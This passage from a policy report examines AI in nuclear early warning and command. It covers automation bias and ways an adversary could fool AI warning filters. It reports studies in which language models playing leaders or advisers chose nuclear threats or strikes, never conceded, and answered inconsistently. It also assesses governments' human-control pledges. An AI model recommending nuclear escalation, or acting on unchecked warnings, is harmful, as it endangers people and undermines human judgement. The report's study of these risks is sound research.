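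The simulated attack of November 1979 would have been harder to recognize as false because its designers meant it to look real. Software would have needed direct access to the satellites and radars to find that they had detected nothing.

Faster analysis could also give the president more time to decide. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess a launch after the satellite detects it. If AI cut this to one minute and every later step began two minutes sooner, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But AI cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any earlier, so a president who waits for radar confirmation at minute fifteen would still have only two minutes. Saving two minutes would also not be enough for a launch on warning against a fifteen-minute submarine attack, because the United States would still be three minutes short of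 launching the whole ICBM salvo.

AI might save much more time before any missile is launched. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, reporting on Correll's remarks, describes AI that flags signs of change long before an analyst could, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. Those signs might include missile trucks leaving their garrisons or an unusual number of submarines putting to sea. With a day's notice, a president could call the other leader and send more American submarines to sea, so that less would depend on firing the ICBMs early. But such signs are ambiguous, and a government's precautions may look like preparations for an attack.

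AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, and observes that no elected leader would defer to an AI even on a Supreme Court nomination. This is a good reason to doubt that a president would let software choose whether to launch, but it is less reassuring about the information the president relies on. A president can spend weeks learning about a prospective judge, but will have only a few minutes to assess a missile warning, mostly from what the warning system and its operators report.

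Not all specialists who worry about AI in NC3 want to exclude it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes an expert roundtable held that February, identifies both a need for policies to reduce the risks and areas where AI may be useful.

### How the information could go wrong

A good filter could make the remaining alarms more dangerous. Suppose AI removes nine-tenths of the three serious alarms a year assumed in the earlier illustration. The risk of a mistaken launch also falls by nine-tenths, but only if staff check the remaining alarms as carefully as before. If they trust the filter so much that one alarm in 100 survives their checks, instead of one in 1,000, the risk returns to its original level. They would also get less practice, because a serious alarm would occur only about once every three years, and many military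 postings are shorter than that.

Another difficulty is the lack of real attacks to train on. A system trained on test launches can learn to recognize a missile, but not to distinguish an attack from a test, an accident or a research rocket. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

Engineers can measure how often a system raises false alarms. If it handles *n* independent, harmless events without raising one, they can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 such events, which would take twelve years to collect at the 1979–80 rate of missile display conferences. But they have to rely on simulations to test whether the system would recognise a real attack, and simulations include only the kinds of attack that someone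 thought to simulate.

An adversary may also try to fool the system. If an attacker learned which combinations of speed, shape and altitude the filter discards, it could try to make real missiles resemble them. A state or group that wanted to cause a false alarm could try to make harmless objects resemble missiles. Planting false documents or messages might be enough to fool software that summarises intelligence. None of this is known to have happened in nuclear warning, but designers have to allow for it because a warning system exists to detect an enemy who wants to evade it.

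AI could also weaken the rule that two independent kinds of sensor must agree. If the same model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, an error in the model could affect both interpretations. As the earlier Bayesian example showed, a shared cause of error quickly makes a second sensor worthless.

Such a link might be hard to find. Two agencies could buy different products built on the same language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. An intelligence summary might also repeat an AI assessment of the radar data, and an officer might then mistake the summary for independent confirmation of the radar warning.

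### Evidence that people trust machines too much

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

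The students had little at stake and much less training than a missile-warning crew, so those percentages should not be applied to NORAD. The experiment is still relevant because it separates two errors that matter in early warning. A crew might miss a real attack because the software did not report it, or believe a false alarm because it came from the software.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore help, but a brief introduction could leave officers more trusting of AI than no training would. The participants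 were members of the public, and none faced the pressure of a real alert.

A case from the 2003 Iraq war is closer to missile warning. An American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew controlled the weapon but had very little time to decide. They acted on the machine's classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

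Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. This correlation across games may exist because automation caused escalation, or because designers more often automated games that were already about nuclear war.

### Epistemic capture

Shanahan thinks advanced AI models increase the familiar risk of automation bias and add a more insidious one, which he calls "epistemic capture". An officer with automation bias gives too little weight to independent evidence. Shanahan's broader warning about AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" suggests that in epistemic capture the officer has little independent evidence left, because AI has selected, ranked and summarised nearly everything that could be used to check its conclusions.

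Better training might persuade the first officer to look at the raw sensor data, but the second officer could be careful and sceptical and still be wrong. In November 1979, officers used direct lines from the sensors to discover that a reported attack was false. If those lines had carried only an AI summary that also used NORAD's output, their check might have confirmed the mistake.

The same problem can affect the choice of response. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive software-generated menus that leave out more creative options. A president who carefully compares five kinds of strike still makes a poor decision if the best course was to wait and the menu did not include waiting. Human planners also leave options out, but a president can ask them what they rejected and why, and may get a less reliable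 answer from a language model.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models choose when they play leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. The best-known results are alarming. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

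Models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against forces in a region, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. They reached all-out strategic war three times, but two of those came from a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

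The rules partly explain these results. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding could therefore lose the game. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a different design, in which the models had no game to win. Researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers, but recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

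In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine language models advised a country that wanted to win a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Four of the models launched in at least 83% of runs in every version of the game, including one in which their side was already certain to win.

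GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the designs.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing among five actions, with no game to win | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader in a contest over territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed final turn | 100% of games |
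| Touchent, in English | Adviser told to win, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one in a single answer. Payne's deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, the differences are so large that no single figure can describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend nuclear use. A government that tested a model in calm, open-ended exercises could misjudge the advice the model would give in a crisis with minutes left.

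Changes that should not matter can also alter the answer. In the version of Touchent's game where the strike was needless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. When the prompt was in English but included an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are too large to be chance.

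Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear course in others. A president's staff who asked once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Asking repeatedly would reveal the inconsistency, but agreement would not prove that the advice was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

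The rate of nuclear threats and strikes also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. This gap may reflect real differences in national policy or stereotypes in the training text, and an American analyst using such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour would need to know which explanation is correct.

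### What the simulations can be used for

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these exercises should not be treated as wargames, because a wargame studies how people make decisions and games between language models reveal only how language models behave. They attribute the models' escalation to training data, since published writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter each other, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

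Their objection is persuasive against using Payne's games to predict what human leaders would do. It is weaker here, because a government that asks a model for options needs to know how the model behaves. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training data, a model may treat deterrent rhetoric as literal and repeat it as advice.

The studies leave out the person who receives that advice. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might be more receptive to it in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues also did not include an option to request more information, which is often the best response to an uncertain warning. When they added "none of the above" for a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

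Jensen and colleagues also collected no human answers, so there is little to compare the models' answers with. They cite an earlier wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues about a U.S.-Chinese crisis, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies with more capable ones, and no comparable public results have appeared for the newest generation. Better models might give steadier advice, or they might give bad advice more convincingly. The older results can't show which, but they are a good reason to test any model repeatedly, in several languages and under time pressure, before using it in nuclear planning.

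### Who would get the extra time

The Pentagon says AI will provide "decision advantage", which could mean giving a president longer to think or acting before the enemy does. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* is a discussion with two former American arms control officials about whether better data and decision support would reduce nuclear risk or only make escalation faster and harder to understand.

History gives some reason to doubt that time saved by AI would go to the president. Earlier warning from satellites made launching on warning more practical for the United States in the 1970s, and new satellites are doing the same for China. In the war with Iran, AI made targeting faster. A nuclear command that gains two minutes could promise them to the president, but planners might instead add checks, prepare more strike options or assume that the forces can respond to an attack that arrives sooner.

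The effect of the two extra minutes therefore depends on the war plan. If the plan is to ride out an attack, the president has hours to decide and does not need the extra time. If the plan depends on launching the ICBMs before they are destroyed, the extra time helps, but it also makes launching on warning look more practical and so easier to keep as a policy.

AI could also leave the other side less time to decide. Faster analysis of satellite images could make mobile missiles easier to find. If it let an attacker destroy 80 of 100 dispersed launchers, instead of the 30 assumed earlier, only 20 would remain to retaliate. The state that owned them would have more reason to launch on warning, even if its leaders only feared that the attacker could find 80.

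## Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

A government that lets AI filter and summarise its missile warnings can still promise that a person will decide whether to launch. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have publicly supported some version of that promise. In January 2021 a U.S. national commission on AI proposed a narrow version, that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Some governments have since promised more, and the wording of each promise determines whether it covers the AI that informs a president or only the final order.

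### In the loop and on the loop

Many of the statements borrow terms from policy on autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack until a person has selected and authorised the target. The Arms Control Association traces this definition to the Pentagon in 2012. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself unless a person stops it.

In a nuclear launch, the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters most when nobody acts. If officers cannot reach the president, a system with a human on the loop fires anyway, while one with a human in the loop does not. The time allowed for a veto also matters. In November 1979 officers needed up to six minutes to judge the alarm false, so a machine that allowed four minutes might have launched before they finished.

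"Human control" could mean either arrangement unless it is defined further. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared understanding of these terms and that national positions remain unclear. A launch chain also has many steps, so a person can be in the loop for the order but not for the assessment that prompted it. Nor does that person have to be the head of state, since in Perimeter it is an officer in a bunker.

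### A four-minute decision under each wording

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports with high confidence that missiles are approaching. Duty officers pass the assessment on without examining the data. The president accepts it, orders retaliation after four minutes, and the crews authenticate the order and launch. The table applies each promise to this case.

| Who and when | Main wording | Would this case break the promise? |
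|---|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | No |
| United States, Britain and France, working paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
| United States, posture review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
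| United States and China, Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Russia, comment to the UN, December 2024 | "human control over the operation of weapons systems and military equipment" that use AI | Unclear |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Probably not |
| India, statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
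| Russia, national report, 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, national report, May 2026 | "in all cases" a human in the loop "for informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use | Arguably |
| Pakistan, statement to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Unclear |

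The strictest promises cover "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. Detection, assessment and the president's briefing all inform the decision, so a person should have a real part in each critical step. Nobody checked the AI's assessment in this case, which probably breaks the 2022 promises of the United States, Britain and France. Those governments could reply that the officers who forwarded the assessment counted as human involvement, or that the assessment was not "critical" because the president also weighed the political situation. There is no agreed definition that would settle the argument.

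Requiring an officer to press a button to confirm each assessment would be a small change to the procedure, but it would remove most of the breach. A human would then be in the loop, even with ten seconds to decide and only the AI's summary to read. It would be harder to call that human control. The 2022 working paper calls for both human control and involvement, so it is somewhat stronger than the American posture review, which calls only for a human in the loop.

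The American wording of May 2026 adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to". Readers could take it to require a person at every stage, or only one person somewhere in the process, such as the general who briefs the president. The change may just be an edit for length, but lawyers would argue over it after an accident.

The British, Indian and Biden-Xi promises cover control of the weapons or of decisions about them. The case does not break these promises because the president gave the order, even if the president knew little about how the software reached its conclusion. India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", is a little broader than the Biden-Xi one because it could include decisions to raise alert levels.

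Russia's two statements are harder to apply. The 2024 comment was about military AI in general. In it, Russia held human decision-makers responsible for the use of force but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. That objection is partly valid, but it also spares Russia from accepting a definition.

Russia's 2026 report to the NPT Review Conference deals directly with nuclear weapons. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on the report, welcomes its sentence on human involvement as apparently new for Russia. It is debatable whether a president who accepts a machine's conclusion in four minutes has exercised "decisive" judgement. Russia could easily claim that this counts, because its doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president. It could probably defend Perimeter on similar grounds,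 since an officer makes the final choice.

China's white paper does not specifically mention nuclear weapons in its sentence on human control. It also says that people must "take the ultimate responsibility", which they can do even when software largely shaped the decision. The white paper may not cover early warning, because a warning satellite is not obviously a weapons system. Automation in early warning is likely to matter more as China moves towards launching on warning.

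Pakistan says that some states have committed to meaningful human control, that it supports the principle, and that all nuclear-armed states should endorse it. Pakistan is supporting a rule more than describing its own procedures. If the rule applied to the four-minute case, the dispute would be over whether a president with four minutes and one source of information has "meaningful" control.

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise to keep humans in control of them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces is less reassuring than no statement at all, because it calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. Officers with standing orders could carry out that plan without any machine making the decision, but the law does not require a person to judge whether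 the attack is real.

### What the promises rule out

The weaker promises still have some effect. A fully automatic system like the one Belyakov wanted, with no one able to intervene, would break nearly all of them. If the president had four minutes to veto the machine's launch, the in-the-loop promises would still clearly forbid the system, but a state that had promised only "human control" could claim that the veto was enough.

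A rule that covered every step of warning would have drawbacks. Computers have processed sensor data for decades, and people cannot inspect every signal. Extra checks would use up some of the few minutes the president has to decide. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that AI could strengthen human control in some uses, and notes that nuclear-armed states still place a high priority on controlling access to nuclear weapons.

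The same article lists features of lower-risk uses, including time for human review, clear criteria for evaluating the system and a way to isolate it if it fails. An AI warning that a president must accept or reject in four minutes falls short on the first two, because it leaves little time for review and there are no real attacks to test the system on. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that even with humans in the loop, software can outpace their supervision or spread errors that nobody notices.

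SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) therefore recommends that states decide how much human control they require and at what level, and set clear red lines. For missile warning, they could require an officer to compare the AI's assessment with raw data from a sensor the software does not process. The four-minute case would plainly break such a rule, and a button-press would not be enough to satisfy it. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, the major nuclear states have not agreed how to put the principle of human control into practice and are not holding talks on it.

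### What binds the United States

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) prohibited American agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of removing a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions on nuclear use. The prohibition lasted less than two years. Its reference to intent left a gap, since agencies can come to rely on software without meaning to remove anyone.

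Other parts of the framework dealt more directly with the four-minute case. Agencies had to warn readers when they distributed intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. For high-impact uses, they had to test systems in realistic conditions, train operators in the systems' limits and guard against overreliance on AI. An automated missile warning might not have counted as "intelligence analysis", but a president who knew that no person had checked an assessment would have had a reason to ask for a second opinion.

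In June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum that had ordered the framework. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The new memorandum says previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and leaves commanders accountable, but its public text does not mention nuclear weapons.

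The new memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet that definition. This does not mean the administration has dropped the stricter nuclear rule, which it had restated in May. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a nuclear provision. The public commitment now rests on a report to an NPT conference, and the public order requiring agencies to follow it is no longer in force. The 2022 posture review is a weak substitute, because the Pentagon has since told senators that it considers the 2018 review sufficient, and that review predates the pledge.

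Congress has put part of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it U.S. policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, or compromise nuclear safeguards such as checks on messages from command authorities.

Section 1638 would not affect the four-minute case. It covers carrying out the president's decision, which human crews did in that case, but not the information that led to the decision. It also sets out what AI "should not" do without imposing a penalty or a limit on spending. Congress's ban on lowering ICBM alert levels is firmer because it denies the Pentagon the money to do so.

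In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch. The bill did not pass, and no later act appears to have gone further than Section 1638.

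The bill would have stopped an American dead hand of the kind Lowther and McGiffin proposed, at least if it launched without a person's approval. It would also have covered the choice of targets, which Section 1638 does not. But a president who ordered a strike because of an AI's mistaken warning would still have complied with the bill.

### The military AI summits

The broadest joint statement came from a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. Its "Blueprint for Action" used nearly the same language as the 2022 working paper, calling human control and involvement "especially crucial" for actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) reports 60 signatories, including the United States, Britain and France. Pakistan also endorsed the blueprint, formally accepting broader language than in its own statement.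 China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint, and Russia did not take part.

Support fell at the next summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop in its national report three months later, so its decision not to endorse the document does not show that it had changed its position on nuclear weapons. But the broadest forum for such language has lost one of its most important backers.

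### Biden and Xi, November 2024

Biden and Xi made their statement at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls it the two countries' first agreement that humans, not AI, would decide on nuclear use, and says it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. Both the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting included the agreement, which gives it a firmer basis than a remark by one side.

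The statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", not the information behind that decision, and the two leaders announced no procedure for carrying it out. China may have accepted this narrow wording because a promise about that information would have raised questions about Chinese satellites, radars and command software. The statement still commits both countries to more than the Chinese white paper does, because it explicitly addresses nuclear use.

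### The AI channel and the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi agreed on two new AI arrangements during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text closely matches the Chinese one, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

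Neither text defines an AI incident, and the passages on AI do not mention nuclear weapons. If faulty software raised an alarm, officials might use the channel to explain what had happened, but they would have only minutes, and China has a record of leaving military calls unanswered. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, which may prove more useful in a crisis than the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments said they would speed up that work.

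The later understanding is much less certain. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not specifically mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would surely count as a major military action.

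Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" suggests that a written text exists, but neither government appears to have published one. China's account is compatible with the American one, but only the American one describes an agreement on military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is Xi's own position, which he had stated in similar terms in September, and it does not refer to military decisions.

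American and Chinese accounts of what the two countries agreed can differ. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's list of the results uses "AI" throughout. Analysts told ABC that competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon, although modest steps might follow.

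If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers conventional operations, but weaker because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The president in the four-minute case was involved, and so were the officers who forwarded a warning they had not checked. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump and Xi could publish a text at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

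## Turning the promise into a rule that can be checked

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made its first attempt to set a common standard for AI in nuclear command systems. Resolution 80/23, which Mexico introduced, passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, although seven had already endorsed human control in some form.

### Resolution 80/23

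The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is not legally binding. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out those policies. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its 2026 agenda.

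This goes further than the Biden-Xi statement because it applies to the systems as well as the decision. In the four-minute case, the president still controls the decision, but nobody has overseen the software. A state could still argue that early warning falls outside "command, control and communications".

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons most nuclear-armed states gave for their votes. India's reasons come from the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the disarmament committee's debate.

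| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the issue among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None recorded |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the states that voted against |
| India | Abstained | States do not agree on what the concepts mean, and AI might improve NC3 |
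| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3, and differences in how states run and disclose these systems |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

The three Western governments, which explained their votes jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), had a fair point about the text. It mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, such as helping to verify it, and leaves out how AI could help catch false alarms. Switzerland voted in favour but also thought the text could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

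But the resolution urged them to publish how they put human control into practice, not to remove AI from NC3. Its first demand explicitly covers systems that already use AI. A government that followed the resolution might then face questions at the UN about what it had published. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding text to create such expectations. The votes on individual paragraphs support this reading. Reaching Critical Will records that eight states voted against the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda.

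The United States also objected more broadly to international rules on AI. In the same session it opposed a more general resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States saw the more general resolution as a step towards "a global governance regime" for the technology.

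Russia's argument about the order of discussion would be stronger if the major nuclear-armed states were holding such talks, but they are not. India's objection is the hardest to answer. The resolution does not define control or oversight, and the Swiss delegate complained that it overlooked what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back".

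### What followed in 2026

The Assembly was due to return to the subject in autumn 2026, but there appear to be no public reports of a new vote. Other forums have taken it up. On 4 December, the states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and their declaration named early-warning systems as well as command and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

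UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has had more success in involving the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT. All five helped fund the centre on AI and security that it set up in the summer, and it planned to open a forum on military AI in October. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. Geiss also said that AI was spreading into so many functions, including early warning, that it was hard to say at what point people would lose control.

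None of this is close to a binding rule. The much longer-running talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a weakened agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

### Four possible bans

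A treaty would first have to define AI. Mennesson and Harjani use the term for systems trained on large sets of data, not systems that follow rules written in advance. Under that definition, a ban on AI launch authority would not cover Perimeter or a new dead hand built with ordinary software. A rule against launching without a person's decision, whatever the technology, would cover both. For early warning, a definition that included all automatic processing would be too broad, because it would forbid radars that have worked safely for decades.

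The table sets out four rules, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| What the rule would forbid | What a state would give up | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Launch authority: a machine ordering a launch without a person's decision | Automatic retaliation if its leaders die or lose contact | Published doctrine, public threats, and missile tests, but not what triggered them |
| Transmission: AI writing, approving or changing a launch order | Some speed, and perhaps some ability to get orders through a damaged network | Antennas, relay aircraft and test broadcasts, but not the software |
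| Sole warning: telling leaders of an attack on the strength of AI alone | Perhaps a minute of decision time, and the cost of staff and separate displays | Radars, and any procedure the state chooses to demonstrate |
| Advice: AI drafting, ranking or recommending nuclear options | Faster planning and simulation of responses | Almost nothing without a leak or a spy |

Most nuclear-armed states would give up little by accepting a ban on automatic systems with launch authority, because few would admit to wanting one. A state whose leaders fear a decapitation strike would give up more. Outsiders could easily miss a violation. The 1984 test of Perimeter's radio link, for example, looked like ordinary missile tests. But a state that used an automatic system as a threat would reveal that it had broken the treaty. The ban would therefore work best against the systems most useful for coercion and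 do little about a secret system meant only as insurance.

A ban on using AI in transmitting launch orders needs careful drafting, because software that reroutes orders after an attack has cut half the links could help a president who wants to wait. The treaty could let software choose the route but forbid it to compose or approve the order. Launch crews already authenticate orders with codes, so they should reject one that software has garbled on the way. A program with access to valid codes is a greater danger, so the rule could require that only people hold the codes.

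A command could evade a ban on AI-only warning by counting two programs built on the same language model as two sources. To prevent this, the rule would have to require an officer to check data from a sensor that the software does not process. If that check added a minute, a president in Blair's timetable would have six minutes to decide instead of seven. The delay would not matter to a state that planned to ride out an attack before retaliating. Either state could still use AI to catch false alarms.

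The broadest rule, which covers advice, would conflict with what the three largest nuclear powers say they want. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. She found that American, Chinese and Russian sources were all interested in using AI for early warning and to support commanders' decisions, and that some Russian sources were interested in using it to help plan retaliation. Chinese experts have also warned against trusting such systems too much.

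The line between information and advice is also unclear. A summary of where Russian missile trucks are parked can steer a president towards a strike even if it contains no recommendation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* notes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decisions, often outside what counts as nuclear command. During a crisis, an aide could ask a general-purpose model a question without anyone else knowing. A government that signed a ban on AI advice might therefore be unable to verify its own compliance. It could more easily keep a narrower rule that no software may rank or recommend nuclear options in the president's emergency conference.

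### Why software is harder to check than a silo

An inspector can look at a pin and its seal to check that a crew has made a missile slower to launch, without learning anything that would make the silo easier to destroy. Checking software would be much harder.

A state is unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine its warning software. If it did, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of a version that both sides had tested. A match would show that the two files were identical, but the command might still run a different program in a crisis, because technicians could install one minutes after the inspectors left. Inspectors would also learn little from reading the file, since a large trained model consists of billions of numbers and even its developers cannot reliably predict its behaviour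 from them.

Random visits would also fail. They work fairly well for silos because a state would have to restore many missiles to gain much by cheating, but a forbidden launch program needs only one computer. If a state hid the program on one of 300 machines, inspectors who examined ten would have about a 3% chance of finding it (10 ÷ 300), even if the state had declared every machine.

Inspection could also do harm. If an enemy knew how warning software separates missiles from harmless objects, it could try to disguise an attack or fake one. With a map of the communications network, it could work out which links to cut. Even a state that is keeping its promise would have good reason to keep these details secret, so a refusal to admit inspectors would not be evidence of cheating.

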